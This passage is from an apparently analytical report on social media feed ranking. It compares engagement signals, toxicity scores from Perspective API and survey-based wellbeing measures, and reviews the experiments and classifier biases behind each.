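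However, the feed became less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's out-group. It became less hostile almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement feed. A person may prefer not to hear from opponents, and a ranking that respects this preference can make their feed calmer but more one-sided.

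The size of this drawback is uncertain. The feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few courteous tweets from the other side to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties according to whether a tweet attacked the out-group. This version greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, so the drawback is avoidable, at least in a small sample. But it works by adding a second value, civility towards opponents, which did not come from the readers' own answers.

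*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

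The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and screened out four who did not. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news and gave that kind of post one coin or less, when an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins.

In the interviews, participants built a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left- and right-leaning posts about as much as a feed ranked by total engagement did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences need not produce an echo chamber.

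The two studies may not conflict. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for somebody else, which invites them to think about what a feed should contain. Someone can want to see their own side's posts and also think that a young voter should hear from both parties.

### Switching the ranking off

If engagement ranking only exploited impulses, people might behave differently once it stopped. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested this with 8 million users of TipTop, her name for an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. TipTop's algorithm ranks posts to maximise the time people spend on the platform. For 2 million users, chosen at random, the platform showed randomly selected posts instead, and the rest kept their usual feed. Kalra tracked political posts that a classifier scored as toxic,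 to pick out attacks on India's Muslim minority.

Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, shared 20% fewer, and spent 35% less time on the platform. But their chance of sharing a toxic post they saw rose by 18%. The people who had previously seen the most toxic content drove this result. They viewed fewer posts overall, sought out the kind the feed no longer showed them, and reported spending more time on other apps. Kalra estimates that cutting a user's exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces their sharing of such posts by only 0.16%.

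But among users who had seen very little toxic content before the experiment, those whose feeds were no longer personalised saw about 13 toxic posts in the month, compared with 10 for those whose feeds still were. Engagement ranking had been showing hateful posts to people who liked them and keeping some of them away from people who did not. In that respect it served both groups' tastes, though the posts the first group liked also harm people who may not use the platform at all.

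Kalra concludes that people's behaviour depends mostly on fixed preferences, but an experiment on X gives a reason to doubt that these preferences existed before the ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

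Switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one increased engagement and moved their opinions to the right on several issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Republicans and independents appear to have accounted for most of the shift. The switch had no detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other.

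Switching the algorithm off did not change any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. Users who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so unmeasured differences between them could also have contributed.

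The experiment tested X's whole ranking system, and the researchers caution that the system's effects may depend on the platform's owner, so they cannot attribute the political shift to engagement weights alone. The result does complicate the idea that engagement simply records what people want, because a user's follows and clicks partly reflect what the ranking showed her earlier. Kalra's participants had all used a personalised feed before her experiment began, so their fixed preferences might also be partly a product of it. But they rarely followed each other on TipTop, so any such influence must have lasted in some other way.

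### How good is the defence of engagement?

Engagement adds up billions of individual choices without requiring people to stop and answer questions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have usually trusted behaviour more than surveys, because respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Engagement also counts tastes that staff or academics might look down on. Cunningham observes that users are often fairly positive about sensitive content. If people enjoy crude jokes or furious partisan commentary and say so when asked, a platform that shows them these things has judged their tastes correctly.

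In September 2026, when Australia was consulting on a law to let users turn ranking off, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warned that engagement can fall by up to 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said that posts from companies, brands and publishers take over. Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, complained that platforms had optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

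Constantin objects that less time on the platform is what the Australian legislators want, and that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. This addresses the fall in engagement but not the fall in satisfaction, which is a stated preference and counts in Instagram's favour. The report of Mosseri's remarks includes no figure for satisfaction and no description of the survey question. The closest independent evidence is weaker than his claim. Milli and colleagues found only a slight preference for ranked tweets, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing.

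Even a large drop in satisfaction would show only that people prefer a ranked feed to a chronological one, whereas critics mainly ask whether some other ranking would serve people better than engagement does. Milli and colleagues' third feed suggests that one could, at least for readers' mood. The defence is therefore only a partial answer to the charge about reflective preferences. Engagement picks up many tastes that people endorse, but it does worst on politics, where people respond most to posts they would rather not see.

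Engagement reveals much less about shared values. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that social media amplifies hostile and divisive content and should not. Many of those adults presumably click on such content themselves, which is consistent with their answers. A click shows what one person wants to see in the next few seconds, and adding up clicks doesn't show what people think everyone should see. On X in 2023, news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, and 11% of those in the ranked feeds. Each user may have found the replacements more entertaining, but users had no way to say whether the public as a whole should see less news.

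## What does a toxicity score measure, and what is lost when it is minimised?

A toxicity score is closer to a shared standard than a click is, because it is based on people's judgements of comments between strangers and is the same for every viewer. For almost ten years the usual source of these scores has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a group within Google. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used the service since 2017, almost two billion times a day.

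### How Perspective produces a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". That last condition goes back to the origins of Perspective, which *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

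To get training data, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and the team merged their ratings into one label. A model trained on these labels estimates how raters would judge a new comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example that if seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, the model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic.

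*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the more recent model. Engineers first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using about 4.6 billion comments and messages and a large multilingual collection of web pages. They then trained it to predict toxicity, using 38 million human-labelled records, most of them in English. The model reads text byte by byte, which is close to letter by letter, so it handles misspellings, emoji and disguised swear words better than a model with a fixed vocabulary would.

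A toxicity score roughly estimates the share of people who would call a comment toxic, and researchers usually read a score of 0.8 as about 80%. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score may not match the actual share, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike the comments on any real site. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

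Each website decides what to do with the score. Talk, a commenting system for news sites, has a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. The software warns anyone whose comment scores higher and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still scores above the threshold, a human moderator decides whether to publish it. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against leaving the decision entirely to software, because the models will always make some mistakes.

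### Who leaves a discussion?

Jigsaw defined toxicity by its effect on readers, but the raters could only guess whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. Their instructions also let them call a comment toxic for rudeness alone, whereas the public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of making someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw trained the model on labels that do not match the definition it gives to users.

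The definition also assumes that a toxic comment affects most readers in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against this, including a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than others. They argue that a comment's effect depends on the reader and is not a property of the text, since the same comment can repel one reader and draw in another. They are right about the definition, but a long thread does not show that nobody left, because it may consist of a few people fighting after everyone else has gone.

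The definition also doesn't distinguish between reasons for leaving a discussion. One reader may leave because someone threatened her, and another because someone contradicted him sharply and correctly. If raters expect both readers to leave, both comments can get a high score.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

Soon after Perspective launched, users found that it gave high scores to harmless sentences that named an identity, such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. According to Rieder and Skop, this worked well for the listed terms but left open how to decide which terms to list.

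Other errors involve the way people speak. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google and Jigsaw acknowledge that Perspective is more likely to give high scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and that it was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Drag queens often use slurs that gay people have reclaimed as jokes or terms of affection. A model given one comment at a time, with no information about the speaker or the audience, has little chance of telling these uses from hostile ones.

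The same weakness affects people who answer abuse or describe it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective has labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful posts) as hateful. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) cites evidence that moderation can wrongly target people who share their own encounters with racism. Someone who quotes an insult shouted at her has to use the words the classifier has learned to penalise.

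Perspective also misses hostile posts that use polite words. Habibi and colleagues list real tweets with their scores. One swears at the millions of Americans who voted for what its author calls racist and hateful nonsense, and scores 0.96. Another proposes putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and "uneducated birth control women" on an island together, and scores 0.57. A filter set at 0.8 would remove only the first. The errors also vary by language. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

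The choice of raters probably explains part of the pattern. Goyal and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group label the same comments, and found that a rater's identity had a statistically significant effect on the labels. But Jigsaw never documented who produced Perspective's own labels, so outsiders can measure the disparities but can't determine their cause. Hartmann and colleagues fairly point out that Jigsaw published much of the evidence against its own product. Its competitors' closed systems may be just as biased, but outsiders can't check them.

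### What replaces Perspective

Perspective still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access in February and is not helping users move elsewhere. It says AI has evolved and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Perspective has no single successor. Hartmann and colleagues compare several candidates:

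- Detoxify is free and open, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time.
- Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy, which the website supplies.

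Some sites are turning to general-purpose language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software who ask about Perspective's closure are advised to use Discourse's AI and automation tools instead.

Guard models make the choice of values easier to see, because someone has to write down what counts as toxic. A forum for gay men could write a policy that permits reclaimed slurs. But the policy's author then has the power that Jigsaw had, and users know no more than before unless the site publishes the policy. Changes to a scoring model can also go unnoticed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of the changes or letting websites stay on an older version. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic, so a website that had kept the same threshold would have been enforcing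 a different rule.

### What removal does to the range of posts

A better classifier would make fewer of these errors, but minimising even a perfect classifier's toxicity score would change what people talk about if some subjects come up mostly in angry language. Habibi and colleagues set out to measure this change.

They randomly drew 5 million political tweets from about 400 million posted by a representative sample of American users. Perspective gave each tweet a toxicity score, and a language model turned each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that locates the text in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. "The CEO resigned yesterday" and "The chief executive stepped down last night" would be near each other, and a sentence on an unrelated topic would be far from both.

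The researchers then deleted every tweet above a chosen toxicity score and compared the cloud of points before and after. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If each cloud has a multivariate normal distribution, the formula is:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) ]

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions of the tweets before and after removal. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how widely the tweets spread in each direction and how the directions vary together, and Σ is the average of the two. The first term grows when the average position moves, and the second when the covariance changes. If both stay the same, D is zero. In one dimension, moving the average by one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.125, while halving the variance around the same average gives about 0.03.

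A toxicity threshold of 0.8 removed 3% of the tweets and clearly distorted the cloud. Removing the same number at random had no effect. Habibi and colleagues also used software to sort the tweets into 67 topics, such as taxes, guns and vaccines, and deleted whole topics at random. They had to delete four topics, or 6% of the tweets, to cause about as much distortion as the toxicity filter did with half as many deletions. The filter caused about 20% of the distortion they could produce by deleting the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud.

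About 96% of the distance came from a reduction in spread, so the filter hardly changed the average tweet but removed unusual ones. It affected insults against politicians the most, but it also strongly affected tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. The results were similar when the insults were excluded, with other classifiers and embedding models, and for German and Italian tweets.

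By this distance measure, the filter changes the tweets as much as deleting four topics would, but the two changes are not equally bad. Deleting a topic such as taxes leaves no tweets about it, whereas the filter thins out many topics and eliminates none. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tweets are worth keeping, so it is hard to call politically biased, but it also counts the loss of a death threat the same as the loss of an unpopular argument.

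### Is it only the swearing?

Habibi and colleagues tested in two ways whether the filter distorts the cloud only because abusive wording has its own region in the space of meanings. If so, the loss would be harmless, since the filter was meant to remove abusive wording.

In one test, GPT-4o mini rewrote in politer language every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. The tweets' average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and their embeddings stayed very close to the originals. Replacing toxic tweets with the polite versions distorted the cloud of embeddings less than deleting them did, which suggests that deletion removed more than toxic wording. The two methods had nearly the same effect for the most toxic tweets, because many of those contained little besides an insult. The advantage of rewriting grew as the threshold fell and the filter caught more tweets that also made a point.

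The other test removed toxicity from the embeddings. The researchers compared highly toxic tweets with their polite versions, found the ten main directions in which the embeddings differed, and removed those directions so that a tweet's position no longer depended on its toxicity. Deleting the toxic tweets still distorted the distribution of the embeddings, though somewhat less than before.

Both tests use the rewritten tweets, so they are not fully independent. But Habibi and colleagues also removed toxicity with a regression on the scores and got similar results. Toxic wording is therefore part of the explanation but probably not all of it, and the filter also removes some of what people were saying.

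One proposal is for platforms to rewrite some toxic posts instead of removing them, but the examples given with it show that the results can be uneven. A tweet that swore at Trump's voters ends with "I strongly disagree with you" after rewriting, which preserves its point. A tweet that insulted the prophet Muhammad becomes a remark that people have described him in various ways, so almost all of its meaning is lost. An antisemitic message to the Auschwitz museum loses its obscenity but still praises Hitler in a hashtag. Rewriting helps the person who posted that message, because it is still hateful but has a better chance of passing a toxicity filter.

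Habibi and colleagues accept that threats and defamation may not be worth keeping in any form, and that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative. Anger can also be part of the message. Post A in the earlier toy feed was angry first-hand testimony, and a polite version would report the same events but conceal how the witness felt. A warning like the one in Talk avoids some of these problems because it leaves the rewriting to the author.

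### From removal to ranking

The study simulates removing toxic posts, while a ranking system usually lowers their scores and leaves them on the site. Downranking is milder in some ways, because people can still find the post on its author's profile, and a post that many users like can overcome the penalty. But a feed has so few places that a modest penalty can hide a post from most people as effectively as deleting it.

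Downranking also affects posts that a filter would keep. The testimony in the toy feed has a toxicity score of 0.7, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep it, but a penalty weight of 0.5 moves it from first place to second. In the Twitter sample, a penalty proportional to toxicity also lowers the ranking scores of the roughly 7% of tweets with toxicity between 0.5 and 0.8, all of which the same filter would keep. Whether downranking distorts a feed more or less than removal therefore depends on the size of the penalty and how close the competing posts' ranking scores are.

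A platform could find out by weighting each post by its number of views and calculating the same distance with and without the penalty. Habibi and colleagues similarly weighted tweets by retweets, and their results barely changed. But they held everyone's behaviour fixed, whereas a penalty might lead some authors to tone down their posts and some quieter users to speak up. Only experiments with live feeds can measure those reactions, and researchers have begun trials that downrank toxic posts.

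Authors may react less to downranking than to removal, because they rarely know it has happened. They can complain about a removed comment or rephrase it, but when a post reaches a tenth of its usual audience, they may conclude that nobody was interested.

### Does filtering bring people back?

The main argument for filtering is that toxic posts silence people too. Habibi and colleagues cite research finding that toxic language discourages participation and disproportionately silences minorities. Other studies have linked hateful posts to violence offline. Filtering can also allow discussions that would not otherwise take place. Jigsaw credits Perspective with helping the *New York Times* triple the number of articles open to comments by sorting comments for moderators.

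This argument points to a gap in the measurement of distortion, which used 5 million tweets from people who were still willing to post. If harassment had already driven some people off Twitter, or kept them from discussing certain subjects, their views were missing from the data before the researchers deleted anything. An unfiltered feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, and nobody has measured how much of the lost variety a filter would restore.

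The best experiments so far concern people who stayed on the platforms. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and comments that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what they would have seen, without telling them.

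| Outcome | Change when the extension hid toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of what users saw | −73% |
| Overall index of engagement | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +22% (1.8 minutes a day) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts on Twitter | −25% |

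The last two rows are the most encouraging for supporters of filtering. When participants saw fewer toxic posts, their own writing became less toxic, even though the extension never hid any of it. If a platform filtered everyone's feed, this effect might spread from user to user.

The fall in engagement is a reason for platforms to hesitate. Cunningham cites this study, with doubts, for his observation that removing sensitive content tends to hurt retention. The observation needs better evidence, because the overall effect was small and the study lasted only six weeks. Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms showed that six weeks is too short to measure retention.

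Participants who engaged less were not necessarily worse off. In a follow-up survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people wanted more money to reread hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which suggests that they disliked the hateful posts. Profane posts had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions. A single toxicity score combines profanity with contempt for a group, although the difference matters a great deal to readers.

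The experiment also found that filtering hardly changed the mix of topics in feeds. This does not necessarily contradict Habibi and colleagues, because opinions within a topic can disappear without changing that topic's share of posts. If each side of every debate had written half the posts on every topic, a filter that removed one side would leave each topic's share unchanged. Habibi and colleagues chose their measure partly because topic shares may not reflect this kind of loss.

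### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Another reason for caution is that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health in a more recent experiment. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. A browser extension hid posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, again for six weeks. The researchers had thought the effect could go either way, but symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

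Loneliness rose even more, by 0.34 SD, which the researchers think mainly explains the harm. People can still learn from a friend's rude post what their friends care about and are arguing over. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friends. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the participant's own side, so the filter was removing allies' anger as well as opponents' abuse.

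This result is surprising and comes from a fairly small sample, so it needs to be replicated. Both experiments also changed the feed of one person at a time. Participants' friends went on arguing in posts that the participants could not see, which may be lonelier than a platform where everyone argues less. People whom harassment had already driven off social media could not take part, although they stand to gain most from a filter. The researchers do not conclude that moderation is futile, and they suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

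### How much moderation does the public want?

Rieder and Skop cite a 2019 survey by the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, in which a large majority of Americans wanted stronger laws against online hate and more options to filter hateful or harassing posts. But in a 2020 Pew survey, which Habibi and colleagues cite, most Americans thought that social media sites censor political views. These opinions are compatible, because a person can want platforms to remove abuse and also distrust the companies that decide what abuse is.

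Habibi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Solomon and colleagues, which found that supporters of the two American parties agree on which hate speech to censor but do not know that they agree. People agree more easily about clear cases than about ordinary comments, though. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a survey of 17,280 people in which participants disagreed to some extent about the toxicity of 85% of the comments.

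These surveys support some filtering, but they do not establish where to put the threshold or how heavy a ranking penalty should be. Wanting more options to filter one's own feed is also different from wanting a platform to rank the same posts lower for everybody. Habibi and colleagues object to using popularity as the test, because majorities have often agreed to suppress the opinions of minorities. This objection is especially strong here because the classifier's known mistakes heavily affect small groups. If most people never write in African American English or use a reclaimed slur, they can support a strict filter without losing any posts of their own.

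## Can wellbeing be used as a ranking signal?

Platforms hide toxic posts partly to spare users distress, but in the 2026 experiment on mental health, people who stopped seeing such posts became more anxious and lonely. A platform could instead try to rank posts by their effect on users' wellbeing, but it would first have to define wellbeing, which can mean at least three things.

- Momentary mood is how someone feels right now, for example cheerful or angry.
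- Satisfaction with life is a person's overall judgement of how things are going. A common survey question, which Stray (2020) discusses in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, asks people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. The answers are about equally reliable across cultures.
- Living well by one's own standards depends on what the person values, such as being a good parent, keeping a faith or understanding politics. It is hard to measure with one question because the standards differ.

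The three can differ within the same person. A woman nursing her dying father may be sad most days, rate her life at 5 and be certain that she is doing what she should.

A ranking system has to score each post before the user sees it, but wellbeing is not a property of a post. In the field experiment reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026), 9,386 people saw 196 million posts and comments over six months, or roughly 20,000 each. If one person's life satisfaction rose from 6 to 7 in that time, nobody could tell which of the 20,000 had helped, or whether the cause was something else, such as a new job. Mood is easier to connect to a single post, but it also depends on what the reader saw just before. Platforms therefore use an intermediate measure, usually a question about one post that people can answer immediately.

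### From a survey answer to a ranking score

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank its short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers weight the answers to correct for who responds, and reduce the five-point scale to a yes or no. They then train a small model to predict the answer, using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. They add the new prediction to the value function, where a high prediction gives a video a modest boost and a low one demotes it.

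The model is better than the rules it replaced, with accuracy up from 59.5% to 71.5% and precision up from 48.3% to 63.2%. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirm, so more than a third of the predicted matches are still wrong. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. But the survey question is about interests rather than wellbeing, and a compulsive gambler could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests.

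Predictions of survey answers are often much too weak to run a feed alone. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and the answers was about 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. If both are normally distributed, a post with an above-average prediction gets an above-average answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such predictions are a poor guide to any single post, but they can still improve a feed slightly over thousands of posts.

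The signal weakens further because survey answers are an imperfect measure of wellbeing. Suppose the answers had a correlation of 0.3 with a post's effect on the reader's life. If the prediction were related to that effect only through the answers, its correlation with the effect would be 0.06.

Surveys have an advantage over engagement data, which comes disproportionately from a small group of very active users. A survey can go to a random sample, including people who rarely engage. But Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, warns that frequent surveys make people stop answering, and that some kinds of people answer more than others. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer a question every day, which would also show how their opinions change as the ranking changes.

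Wording affects the result too. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. Most answers on five-point scales are 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is so easy to satisfy that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A platform may also have its own reasons for preferring one wording, as Facebook apparently did with "good for the world".

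### What the platforms' own experiments found

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is compatible with Cunningham's experience that people often call misinformation worth their time, because a post can get decent survey answers and still drop in the feed if engagement alone would have put it higher. The test shows that survey predictions can change what people see, but it did not measure whether anyone was better off.

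Facebook presented Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), the metric it switched to in 2018, as a way to improve wellbeing. Stray traces the argument to research suggesting that people benefit from talking with friends online and feel worse when they only scroll. The company accepted a drop in use, telling investors that related updates to video recommendations had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But in 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users of the new ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing.

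Instagram got a similar result when it hid the number of likes on posts. Reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that, in its experience, "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce the number of teenagers who get unwanted messages from strangers, for example, but making teenagers happier is much harder.

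According to the same workshop, ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, or less than a tenth of a point on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. Small effects are expected because health, money, work and family also affect how people feel, and most experiments change only part of what someone sees on one or two apps. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings and found no detectable effect on the WHO-5, a wellbeing questionnaire that asks, among other things, how often people wake up feeling fresh and rested. They could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

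Small effects also take a lot of people to detect. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, if split evenly, had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 SD. It is therefore good evidence that MSI had little or no effect on average wellbeing within six months. Smaller studies can miss an effect of that size even when they measure everything correctly.

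Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD after toxic posts disappeared from the feed, which is an exception to this pattern. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks improved their wellbeing by 0.09 SD. The two effects run in opposite directions, and someone who quits loses both the harms and the benefits of the platform, so editing a feed could plausibly have a larger effect than removing it. The symptoms were still elevated after twelve weeks, but the sample was small, and small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size.

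### Why a null result does not show that feeds are harmless

Most of these experiments compare one feed with another, so if both feeds made people equally miserable, the difference would be zero.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may come from a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. The paper describes a change to YouTube's recommendations designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. A test of average wellbeing might not detect the effect of that change at all.

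Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. Publishers say they adapt their work to the ranking, but they have no reason to do so when only 1% of users get a new version. Friends in the two groups also influence each other. If a feed changed how a pupil's classmates spent their evenings, the pupil could be affected even with a different feed.

Population surveys can detect such changes but are poor at identifying their causes. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* found that over the past decade, under-25s' ratings of their lives fell by almost one point out of ten in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while young people's ratings rose in the rest of the world. The report concludes that heavy social media use appears to be contributing to falling wellbeing in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. This is a reason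 to keep looking for harm, but it doesn't show that ranking is to blame, because heavy use involves much more than the order of posts.

### Asking people whether they will come back

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, though several platforms said privately that it could. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since published some in *Retentive Relevance* (2026). They tested a new survey question, asking users right after a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and separately asked other samples of users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time.

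The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. They started with a model that used the person's past behaviour and added one survey answer at a time.

| What the model knew | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
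| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. To use it in ranking, the team trained a model to estimate the probability *p* that a user would say they were likely to return, and adjusted each video's score as follows:

- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus;
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*;
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

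In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. Sessions per user, a measure of retention, rose by 0.03%, which is a tiny gain but larger than the margin of error of 0.026.

This is a well-designed measure of retention, but it doesn't measure wellbeing. Someone who regrets her evenings on the app and knows she will be back tomorrow should answer "very likely". In the abstract of the 2025 version, Bakhshi and colleagues criticised engagement signals for missing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the published version, they refer only to users returning to the platform, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

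"Worth your time" is closer to a considered judgement, but it didn't improve the prediction of next-day return. A company that weighted measures only by how well they predict next-day return would therefore give it no weight. That would be hasty even on commercial grounds. Answers to the question about interests also didn't predict who came back, yet Meta reports that ranking by them increased retention. A survey answer can apparently improve a feed even if it is not much use for predicting one person's behaviour the next day.

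The model also loses information about ambivalence. The team left out everyone who answered "neither likely nor unlikely" because including them made the model's predictions worse. This makes sense for engineers who want a clear signal, but it means that people who are ambivalent about a video have no influence on what the model learns.

### Comfort and disturbing posts

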